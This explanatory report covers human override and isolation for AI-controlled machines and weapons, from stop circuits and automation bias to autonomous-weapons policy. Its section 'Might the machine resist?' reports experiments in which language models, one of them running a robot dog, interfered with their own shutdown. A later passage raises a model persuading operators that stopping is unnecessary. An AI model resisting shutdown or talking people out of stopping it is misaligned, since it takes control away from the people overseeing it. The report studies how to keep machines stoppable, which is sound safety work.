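False alarms matter because most instructions are harmless. If 1 instruction in 1,000 is malicious, a filter that blocks 91% of safe instructions would stop about 909 safe instructions for every malicious one it receives. A filter based on Llama Guard, a model for detecting unsafe content, blocked 1.67% of safe instructions. At that rate, it would stop about 17. Owners are likely to switch off a filter that blocks nearly everything they ask for, so one with fewer false alarms could prevent more harm even if it misses more attacks.

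### The Unitree vulnerability

An attacker who takes over a robot's computer doesn't need to get past the AI model's refusals. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take complete control of robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

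The attack works over a short-range wireless link, so an infected robot could infect others nearby even if the fleet were kept off the internet. A true air gap would have stopped this spread because it rules out wireless links too. One security specialist advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks.

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May, and it stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. The published demonstration only restarts a robot, so the case shows what an attacker could do rather than harm that anyone suffered. But police in Nottinghamshire, England, had already begun testing one of the robots, a Go2.

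The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds cybersecurity requirements where security affects safety, but it covers only industrial robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which focused on physical safety, such as collisions and falls, with less work on cybersecurity and standards.

### Protection in the model and in the machine

Training and refusals depend on what the model can recognize. Force limits and interlocks restrict what the machine can physically do, so they protect against different dangers.

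| Danger | Training and refusals | Force limits and interlocks |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks the robot to put a power bank in water | Can catch it | Miss it, because the movement is gentle |
| The robot pours boiling water over a hand | Can catch it if the model notices the hand | Usually miss it |
| The arm swings into someone the model didn't see | Miss it | Stop the arm or soften the blow |
| An attacker controls the robot's computer | Miss it | Still work if that computer can't change them |
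| A walking robot loses power and falls | Miss it | May cause it, if they cut the power |

A robot needs both a well-trained model and physical safeguards such as force limits and interlocks. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 dangerous situations involve the robot hitting someone and 40 involve a gentle but harmful action. The model's training prevents 20% of the collisions and 80% of the harmful actions. Force limits and interlocks prevent 99% of injuries from collisions but none from the harmful actions.

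With training alone, 56 of the 100 situations end in harm. With force limits and interlocks alone, about 41 do. With both, between 8 and 9 do, nearly all because of actions that are gentle but still harmful. Better force limits would prevent almost none of these, so the owner should improve the model's judgement or restrict what the robot handles. For example, a home robot that may carry only cold drinks can't scald anyone by pouring them, even if its model fails to detect a hand.

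## When can a human stop an AI-controlled machine in time?

A person can stop a machine in time if they can notice the problem, decide what to do and send the command, and the machine can come to rest, before it causes harm. There is usually enough time for this with a heating system, but often not with a fast robot arm or a car. People also tend to stop paying attention to automation that nearly always works, so they may miss a problem even when they have time to deal with it.

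### The time condition

As a formula, the condition is

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where $t_{\text{harm}}$ runs from the start of the fault to the injury or damage. This is slightly stricter than necessary for a moving machine, which covers less ground while braking than at full speed.

Suppose a robot arm swings the wrong way at 2 metres a second. It would hit someone standing a metre away after half a second. If a worker needs 1.5 seconds to notice, decide and press a stop button, the arm travels 3 metres in that time, plus another 0.4 metres if it takes 0.4 seconds to brake. Few factory arms can reach that far, so the movement would usually be over before the button had any effect.

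A heating loop gives the operator much more time. Suppose an AI controller lets the water drift from 60 °C to a dangerous 90 °C over 30 minutes, and an alarm sounds at 65 °C, five minutes in. The operator spends five minutes checking a second gauge and five more walking to a valve and closing it. The water keeps warming for another three minutes. The warming therefore stops after 18 minutes, 12 minutes before the water would have reached 90 °C.

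That result depends on the alarm. Without it, the operator has to notice the drift during a routine inspection, with at least 13 minutes left for the other steps. If inspections happen once an hour, the chance that one falls within the first 17 minutes is 17 in 60, or about 28%.

Slowing the machine also helps. Technicians who program a robot by hand inside its fence normally limit it to 0.25 metres a second. At that speed, it moves less than 40 centimetres during a person's 1.5-second reaction. If a machine has to move fast, an automatic interlock can stop it instead of a person, because a sensor and a relay can react in a tenth of a second or less.

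### Approval, veto and emergency stop

Human override takes three main forms, which differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Form | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Permits an action before it begins | The machine waits |
| Supervision with a veto | Watches and cancels bad actions | The machine carries on |
| Emergency stop | Halts the machine when danger appears | The machine carries on |

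Requiring a person to approve each action largely avoids the time condition, because the machine can't start until someone has checked the action. The person still needs a way to stop an approved action that goes wrong, and waiting has to be safe. Checking 1,000 robot actions a day at 10 seconds each would also take nearly three hours, and approval can become routine, as it can under a two-person rule.

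An owner can save time by having someone approve a robot's whole plan at once. But the robot may then meet something that wasn't in the plan, such as a child walking into the kitchen.

Supervision with a veto takes less work than approval but more attention. ENEOS, whose AI model sets valves at a Japanese chemical plant, used approval for six months before moving to supervision with a veto. A built-in delay can make a veto more useful. If the machine announces each valve change a minute before making it, the operator has that minute to object. A delay that long wouldn't work for a car, which has to steer in response to the road.

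### Three categories of stop

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | The machine may coast, drop its load or fall over |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then the power goes off | Braking needs working motors and controls |
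| 2 | The motors brake the machine and the power stays on | A later command can start it moving again |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits an ordinary pause in production, but it leaves the motors ready to carry out the next command, including a bad one from an AI model.

Leaving the power on briefly can sometimes protect someone sooner than cutting it immediately. A heavy blade may spin for a long time without power but stop much sooner if its motor brakes it. A walking robot that sat down before losing power would be making a category 1 stop, in which a machine uses its power to stop and the power is then cut. In either case, a separate safety controller should manage the stop rather than the model, and a timer should cut the power even if the controlled stop fails.

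### Machines that can't simply stop

Some machines cannot quickly reach a safe state. An aircraft that shuts down in flight will crash unless someone can glide it to a landing. Its crew must be able to disconnect a faulty controller without losing the engines, the control surfaces or accurate instruments. Overriding the controller therefore means handing control to a replacement, such as a pilot or a simpler autopilot.

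A power grid has a similar problem because supply has to match demand at every moment. Disconnecting part of the grid protects generators and lines, but it leaves hospitals and water pumps on backup power, and the sudden change can overload the rest of the grid. When the Spanish and Portuguese grids failed on April 28, 2025, the final collapse took less than a minute, and restoring power took until the next morning. Operators can't discuss a response in under a minute, so automatic relays have to act first. An AI system that runs part of a grid needs a conventional controller ready to take over.

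Cars are somewhere in between, because a parked car is safe but one that stops in a live lane may not be. NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can’t Run from the Law* (2026) reports that driverless taxis in Northern California had stalled in busy intersections and obstructed emergency vehicles. Ideally, a car's emergency stop should include finding somewhere to pull over, which requires the steering and sensors to keep working.

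### Why supervisors fail

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating a job can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including the emergencies they couldn't plan for. After months with little practice, the operator has to take over when the process is behaving strangely. Bainbridge also cited evidence that even motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens.

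Experiments support the point about attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a simulated flying task while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. Participants who only had to monitor the engines caught nearly all of the failures, which suggests that other duties are a large part of why operators miss them.

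*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students fly a simulated aircraft with or without an aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. When the aid did not point out certain events, students using it responded to only 59% of them, while students without it responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted accurate gauges, students using it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. Trained operators may do better than students, but they also spend years with aids that are usually right.

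These effects can cancel out much of the benefit of a better AI controller. In an invented example, a controller makes 100 dangerous errors a year and its operator catches 82% of them, so 18 get through. A new version makes only 10, but the operator becomes less vigilant and catches 33%, so about 7 get through. A tenfold reduction in the controller's errors has therefore made the plant less than three times as safe.

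Skills can also fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain part of the drop. The result still suggests that operators should regularly practise without the AI, as CISA advises for plants.

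Even an alert, skilled operator can receive too much information. In the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the UK regulator HSE. A person can't decide how to respond to each alarm at that rate, so with more alarms they can take longer to notice the one that matters.

### The Uber test car

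In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

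| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
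| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Begins to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore failed to determine that she was crossing the road, even though it had detected her early enough.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. The car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 miles an hour under full braking. An operator watching the road could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The alert left only 0.2 seconds, which was too short for an operator who waited for it to do anything useful.

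Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It expected the operator to handle real emergencies during that second, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash when the delay ended, the system didn't brake hard to soften the impact.

The company had removed two other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In a closed-course reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, a standard car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

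The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, since she had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment among the contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green disputes this ranking, arguing that the operator would inevitably lose vigilance after the car had made 72 routine trips along the route.

Green is right that replacing the operator would not have solved the problem, though "inevitable" goes too far for someone who chose to watch a video. The NTSB's review of the research concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and worse at it when the system rarely fails. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

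When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car and added a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also moved its own radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Keeping the emergency braking on is probably the most valuable change, because it works even if both people are distracted.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

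Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software pushed their noses down because of a faulty sensor reading. The Lion Air crash off Indonesia in October 2018 killed 189 people, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157. The software, known as MCAS, followed fixed rules and involved no machine learning. But the crews had to recognize that the automation was wrong and take control from it, a problem that could arise with any AI controller.

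MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. It relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor's reading stayed high, it acted again five seconds later. Two separate cutout switches disconnected the stabilizer's motor.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond quickly. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, without simulating a failed sensor. On the real flights, the bad sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the test left out most of the confusion the crews faced.

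KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's official investigation of the Lion Air crash, examined how quickly the pilots reacted. According to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*, Boeing had assumed in its assessment that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the crew that crashed and a different crew on the same aircraft the evening before both took about eight.

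The earlier crew landed safely, so the extra five seconds did not decide the outcome. Its captain noticed that the aircraft was repeatedly lowering its own nose and used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again and the crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight.

The crew on the next flight briefly prevented MCAS from acting by extending the wing flaps, since it worked only with the flaps retracted. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew kept countering it but never disconnected it. They had time to press a switch, but never identified which system they needed to switch off.

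The Ethiopian crew did apparently use the cutout switches, but this didn't undo the nose-down setting MCAS had already made, just as unplugging the model at the hypothetical water plant wouldn't undo a bad dose. The pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Data from about 32 seconds before impact suggest that the motor had been reconnected, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

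These cases suggest that a human override needs one clearly labelled control that disconnects the automation, and a second, equally simple step that returns the machine to a condition a person can manage. Designers should also test the override with people who haven't been told what will fail, and with every alarm the fault would trigger.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

In November 2026, California barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while workers cleared debris. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

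*A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) describes how police officers with no direct control over a robotaxi stopped it by using their own vehicles to close the gap it was edging towards. The car then went back to its place in the stopped traffic. This worked because the car was moving slowly and would not drive into an obstacle. Stopping a car at full speed this way would be dangerous.

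California had already set time limits for remote help. The state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to answer emergency workers within 30 seconds, and to direct their cars out of a restricted emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an order. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 870 metres in 30 seconds and 3.5 kilometres in two minutes. These limits are useful for moving a stalled car away from a fire engine, but they are far too long to protect road workers from a car already approaching them.

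Remote staff can also become overloaded. Suppose one person supports 20 cars, and each car needs a minute of help per hour at random times. That person is busy a third of the time, so about one request in three has to wait. If all 20 cars need help at once, the last one waits 19 minutes. Waymo had this kind of problem during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, when dark traffic lights caused a surge of requests and slow replies contributed to congestion.

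Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, the company counts 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Sataua quotes Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, who cautions that the software and vehicles changed constantly during those miles, so the older results may not apply to today's cars.

The crash figures and the ban are compatible. Waymo says that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't appear in its crash statistics. But a car driving among road workers could kill several people. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company's June recall filing described more than a dozen earlier entries into closed freeway work zones. After the first fix failed, the state reasonably suspended freeway driving,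 where the problem kept recurring, and let city rides continue.

A remote supervisor probably couldn't have prevented these incidents reliably. If a car doesn't recognize that a lane is closed, nothing triggers a request for help. Road crews could protect themselves better with a signal that the car must obey regardless of what its cameras detect, such as an electronic boundary around the work zone. That would work only if crews set it up correctly and someone kept the signal secure.

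### Might the machine resist?

In the cases so far, the machine stopped once someone sent the command. But in Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, though ambiguous instructions may explain this.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had suggested that explanation for Palisade's earlier, software-only experiments. The models were asked to finish a set of arithmetic problems and to allow shutdown, and it may not have been clear which instruction took priority. BlueDot published a small replication that tested this on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model interfered with shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs under the original instructions, and in none of 100 runs when the instructions made shutdown the highest priority.

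This is good evidence that ambiguity mattered for that model, although zero in 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Clear wording doesn't seem to solve the problem for every model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some of which interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. On the robot dog, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour but did not end it in simulation.

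The cause matters for predicting what future models will do. A model that misread its priorities needs clearer instructions, while one that protects its ability to finish a task might find new ways to do so. In both cases, the machine keeps moving after a person presses the button. Ordinary owners will also write ambiguous instructions, so a safe robot has to stop even when its instructions conflict.

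### A stop circuit the model can't reach

The robot dog's shutdown depended on code that the model could edit. A hardwired emergency stop avoids this problem because it works without software.

In a typical emergency stop circuit, a small current flows through closed contacts in the button and holds a relay shut, which lets power reach the motors. Pressing the button opens the contacts and stops the current. A spring then opens the relay and the motors lose power, so they won't move whatever commands a model sends. The brakes on a robot arm need power to stay off, so they close when the power fails.

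The same circuit stops the machine if its wire breaks, so the most likely fault is a safe one. Engineers usually duplicate the contacts and relays in case one sticks. The button stays down until someone releases it, and even then the machine should not move until a person gives a separate command to restart it.

A mobile robot can't trail a wire, but it can carry a separate receiver that cuts the power unless it keeps getting a radio signal from a handheld transmitter. If the transmitter's battery runs out or the robot moves out of range, the robot stops. Some factories also give technicians a switch that they must hold halfway down for the robot to move. The robot stops if they let go, or if they squeeze harder, as someone might in a panic.

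For a single machine with a safe state, a circuit like this lets a person stop the machine whether the model misunderstood an instruction, is still pursuing its task or is under an attacker's control, as long as the model can't alter the circuit. The designer also has to keep the button out of the robot's reach, because its arm might otherwise block access to the button or damage it.

An emergency stop button depends on how quickly someone presses it, so a fast robot arm also needs a fence or a sensor that opens the stop circuit automatically. A model might also persuade the operator that stopping is unnecessary, but that wouldn't affect a sensor.

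Stopping one machine leaves any others that the model controls still running. A warehouse with 150 robots needs a stop circuit in each robot and a way to open all the circuits at once without using the software that the model uses.

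## What do isolation and override mean for weapons?

A weapon's radio link lets a person call off an attack, but it also gives the enemy something to jam or hijack. Cutting the link protects the weapon from interference and removes the person's control. A water plant can avoid this conflict by putting an operator next to the pump, but the operator of an attack drone may be 10 kilometres away.

Shutting down a weapon is also less likely to be safe than shutting down an industrial plant. A chemical company loses money when a safety system stops its plant by mistake, but a missile may get through if an air-defence battery shuts down during an attack.

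### When the radio link fails

An enemy jams a link by broadcasting noise on its frequencies and hijacks it by sending false commands. Encryption makes hijacking hard but doesn't prevent jamming. In open air, the strength of the jamming relative to the operator's signal is roughly

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_j}{P_o}\left(\frac{d_o}{d_j}\right)^2$$

where $P_j$ and $P_o$ are the power of the jammer and the operator's transmitter, and $d_j$ and $d_o$ are their distances from the drone. Suppose the jammer is beside the target, the operator is 10 kilometres from it, and both transmit at the same power. Halfway there, the two signals are equally strong. One kilometre from the target, the jamming is 81 times as strong.

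A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre to its target in 36 seconds. The operator tends to lose control just when the drone's camera would give the clearest view of what it is about to hit.

The designer has to decide beforehand what the drone will do without a link.

| Response to losing the link | Who chooses the target | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lands, turns back or crashes | Nobody, since the attack ends | A jammer is enough to defeat it |
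| Homes in on a target the operator has marked | The operator | Nobody can call it off if a civilian walks up |
| Searches for a target | The software | Nobody checks the target before the strike |

A cable can keep a drone under human control when radio signals are jammed. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail an optical fibre, but the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

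### Drones that finish the attack alone

Most of the AI-guided drones reported in Ukraine seem to home in on a target that a person has chosen. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June that people still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. In *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (Babych, 2026), an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment said in August that Ukraine's drones could complete an attack after jamming cut the link.

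Ukraine used a similar method in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then adjust their course and prioritize targets without a signal.

Some Russian drones may need even less human involvement. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, which can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. A Russian Molniya drone that hit a Ukrainian facility in July 2026 had a camera and a computer but no control antenna, according to *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026).

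The missing antenna suggests that nobody could recall the Molniya after launch. But someone could have loaded the facility's location or picture beforehand, so the missing antenna doesn't show that software chose the target. Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and soldiers, who can examine a wreck but can't see how Russia programmed it. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported in September that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

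A drone's battery limits how much harm it can do on its own, much as the one-day chlorine tank limits an overdose. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip 200 metres wide can search about 6.7 square kilometres in 20 minutes. A timer that ends the search after one minute reduces the area to about 0.33 square kilometres, which a commander can check for civilians much more thoroughly.

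### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Human supervision can also fail when the link works and the crew is at the controls. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot's computer classifies what its radar detects and can recommend firing or fire automatically.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew checked for the coded reply that identifies friendly aircraft, received none and fired, killing Kevin Main and David Williams.

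The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had followed the rules for self-defence. It blamed several factors, including classification criteria that were too broad for the missiles Iraq was thought to have, and a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment. The battery's own communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see all nearby air traffic.

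A minute was enough time to press a button, but the crew had little independent information to check the computer's classification against. The board also found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, which encourages automation bias. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing.

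On April 2, a Patriot computer misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the plane's pilot, Nathan White, was killed. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it could fire once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It concluded that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but conditions in Iraq were very different. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, which is only about one per 20,000 missions but 2 of the 11 targets they engaged. The board called for more operator oversight and better identification of friendly aircraft.

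### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It permits them if commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

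The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive, but the text doesn't require one. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version had no such requirement either.

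| The directive requires | It leaves open or exempts |
|---|---|
| Realistic tests against enemies who adapt | How low the failure rate must be |
| Attacks that stay within the time and area the commander intended | How long or large those may be |
| Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Whether a person can reach the weapon after launch |
| Approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding | Semi-autonomous weapons and several kinds of defensive weapon |

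If a weapon can't complete its attack within the intended limits, it must end the attack or request more input from the operator. A drone whose communications are jammed can't contact the operator, so under this rule it would have to end the attack once it reached those limits.

The exemptions cover much of what armies use now. A drone that homes in on a target its operator selected counts as semi-autonomous, so it doesn't need the senior review. Supervised systems that defend staffed bases against sudden missile attacks are also exempt, and these probably include a Patriot in automatic mode. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified the process without adding major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

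The distinction between selecting and searching can become unclear during a mission. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a specific group that an operator chose, but it doesn't specify whether the drones may search for the group's members one by one.

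### Has the directive changed?

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered an update within 90 days, so it was due by September 3.

The Pentagon also hasn't finished carrying out its existing policy. The directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's plan for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that government auditors found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled only three of its 10 positions as of February.

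The military is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for drones and other autonomous systems is due to begin initial operations by October 2027.

### Should human control be a binding rule?

Supporters of a binding rule argue that a policy the Pentagon can rewrite or waive is too weak. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for national law and an international treaty, and pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. In September 2025, 42 countries backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

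In June 2026, a US Senate committee approved a draft law that would require ways for people to supervise weapons, intervene and end an attack (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also create a record of failures and near misses. The draft would allow autonomous weapons and encourages the Pentagon to make full use of them.

Opponents argue that the right amount of human control depends on the situation. Just Security notes that the United States made this argument at the United Nations in 2016. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a group of incoming missiles, and the ship could be sunk if a person had to approve each shot. A country whose drones needed a live link would also be at a disadvantage against one whose drones didn't. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy might be outdated within six months.

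A treaty would also be hard to verify. Just Security describes the Altius, a US-made drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although its operators still approve each attack. An inspector who examined one couldn't tell whether its owner would require human approval for attacks in a war, because that requirement may be a setting or a written procedure.

The argument about speed is strong for missile defence and weaker for attack drones. The operators in Operation Spiderweb chose their targets before the drones lost contact, so a rule requiring a person to choose each target or specific group would still have allowed much of what made the drones effective. It would rule out a drone that searches for any soldier it can find. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for the directive's 2023 update, thinks the directive adapts well to new technology, but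 he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by legally requiring humans to make decisions about force.

Even a binding rule would need to specify what a person must check. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped organize 1,000 US attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school listed as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. A person who approves targets may still miss such a mistake if the target list is wrong.

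### AI models on classified networks

The Pentagon also runs general-purpose AI models on classified networks, which are isolated from the internet to protect secrets. This isolation also prevents the developer's staff from monitoring how people use the model, correcting a fault remotely or switching the model off. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over how much control a developer still has.

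Anthropic was the first AI company allowed onto these networks, according to Tom's Hardware. Its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon demanded the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal.

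The Pentagon argued that Anthropic could change the model's weights and safeguards. It also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. A senior official wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

Anthropic replied that it has no "kill switch" and can't see what its models do once the Pentagon deploys them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It added that the Pentagon can test each model before deploying it. Newsday reports that the company also told the court it can't manipulate Claude on classified networks. In a parallel California case, the judge found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access.

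On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such changes. The dissenting judge thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a company openly enforcing its terms.

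In August, the California judge set aside a separate designation made under a narrower law. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

Each side is partly right on the technical question. Isolation prevents a developer from disabling a model during an operation, but the developer's training influences how every new version behaves. The Pentagon can keep the old version while it tests the new one, though tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Any developer's model carries this risk, so replacing Anthropic wouldn't remove it.

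The two sides also disagree about who should be able to stop a model. AFPI, a policy group that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier should not have a "private veto" over lawful operations. The June White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires those systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor them and take corrective action.

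Excluding the developer from the decision to stop a model reduces wrongful stops but makes a dangerous model more likely to keep running. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Pentagon and the developer each fail to stop a dangerous model 1 time in 10 and each wrongly stop a sound one 1 time in 100. If either can stop the model and their mistakes are independent, a dangerous model keeps running 1% of the time and a sound one is wrongly stopped about 2% of the time. If only the Pentagon can stop it, those figures are 10% and 1%.

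A chemical company would probably accept that exchange, but a military might not, because a wrongful stop during an attack could get people killed, and a supplier that objects to the operation might stop the model. If only the military can stop the model, however, it has to do the monitoring that the developer would otherwise help with. For that, it needs people inside the classified network who understand the model, and a stop switch that the model can't reach.

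### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have some of the strictest barriers against unauthorized use. Many US weapons have a *permissive action link*, a built-in lock that prevents the weapon from being armed without the right code. Entering too many wrong codes can disable the weapon. Launch crews also work under the two-person rule. Neither barrier limits the US president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

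In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement isn't binding and has no way to check that either country complies. The Senate committee's draft would write a similar rule into US law by barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that the draft wouldn't ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

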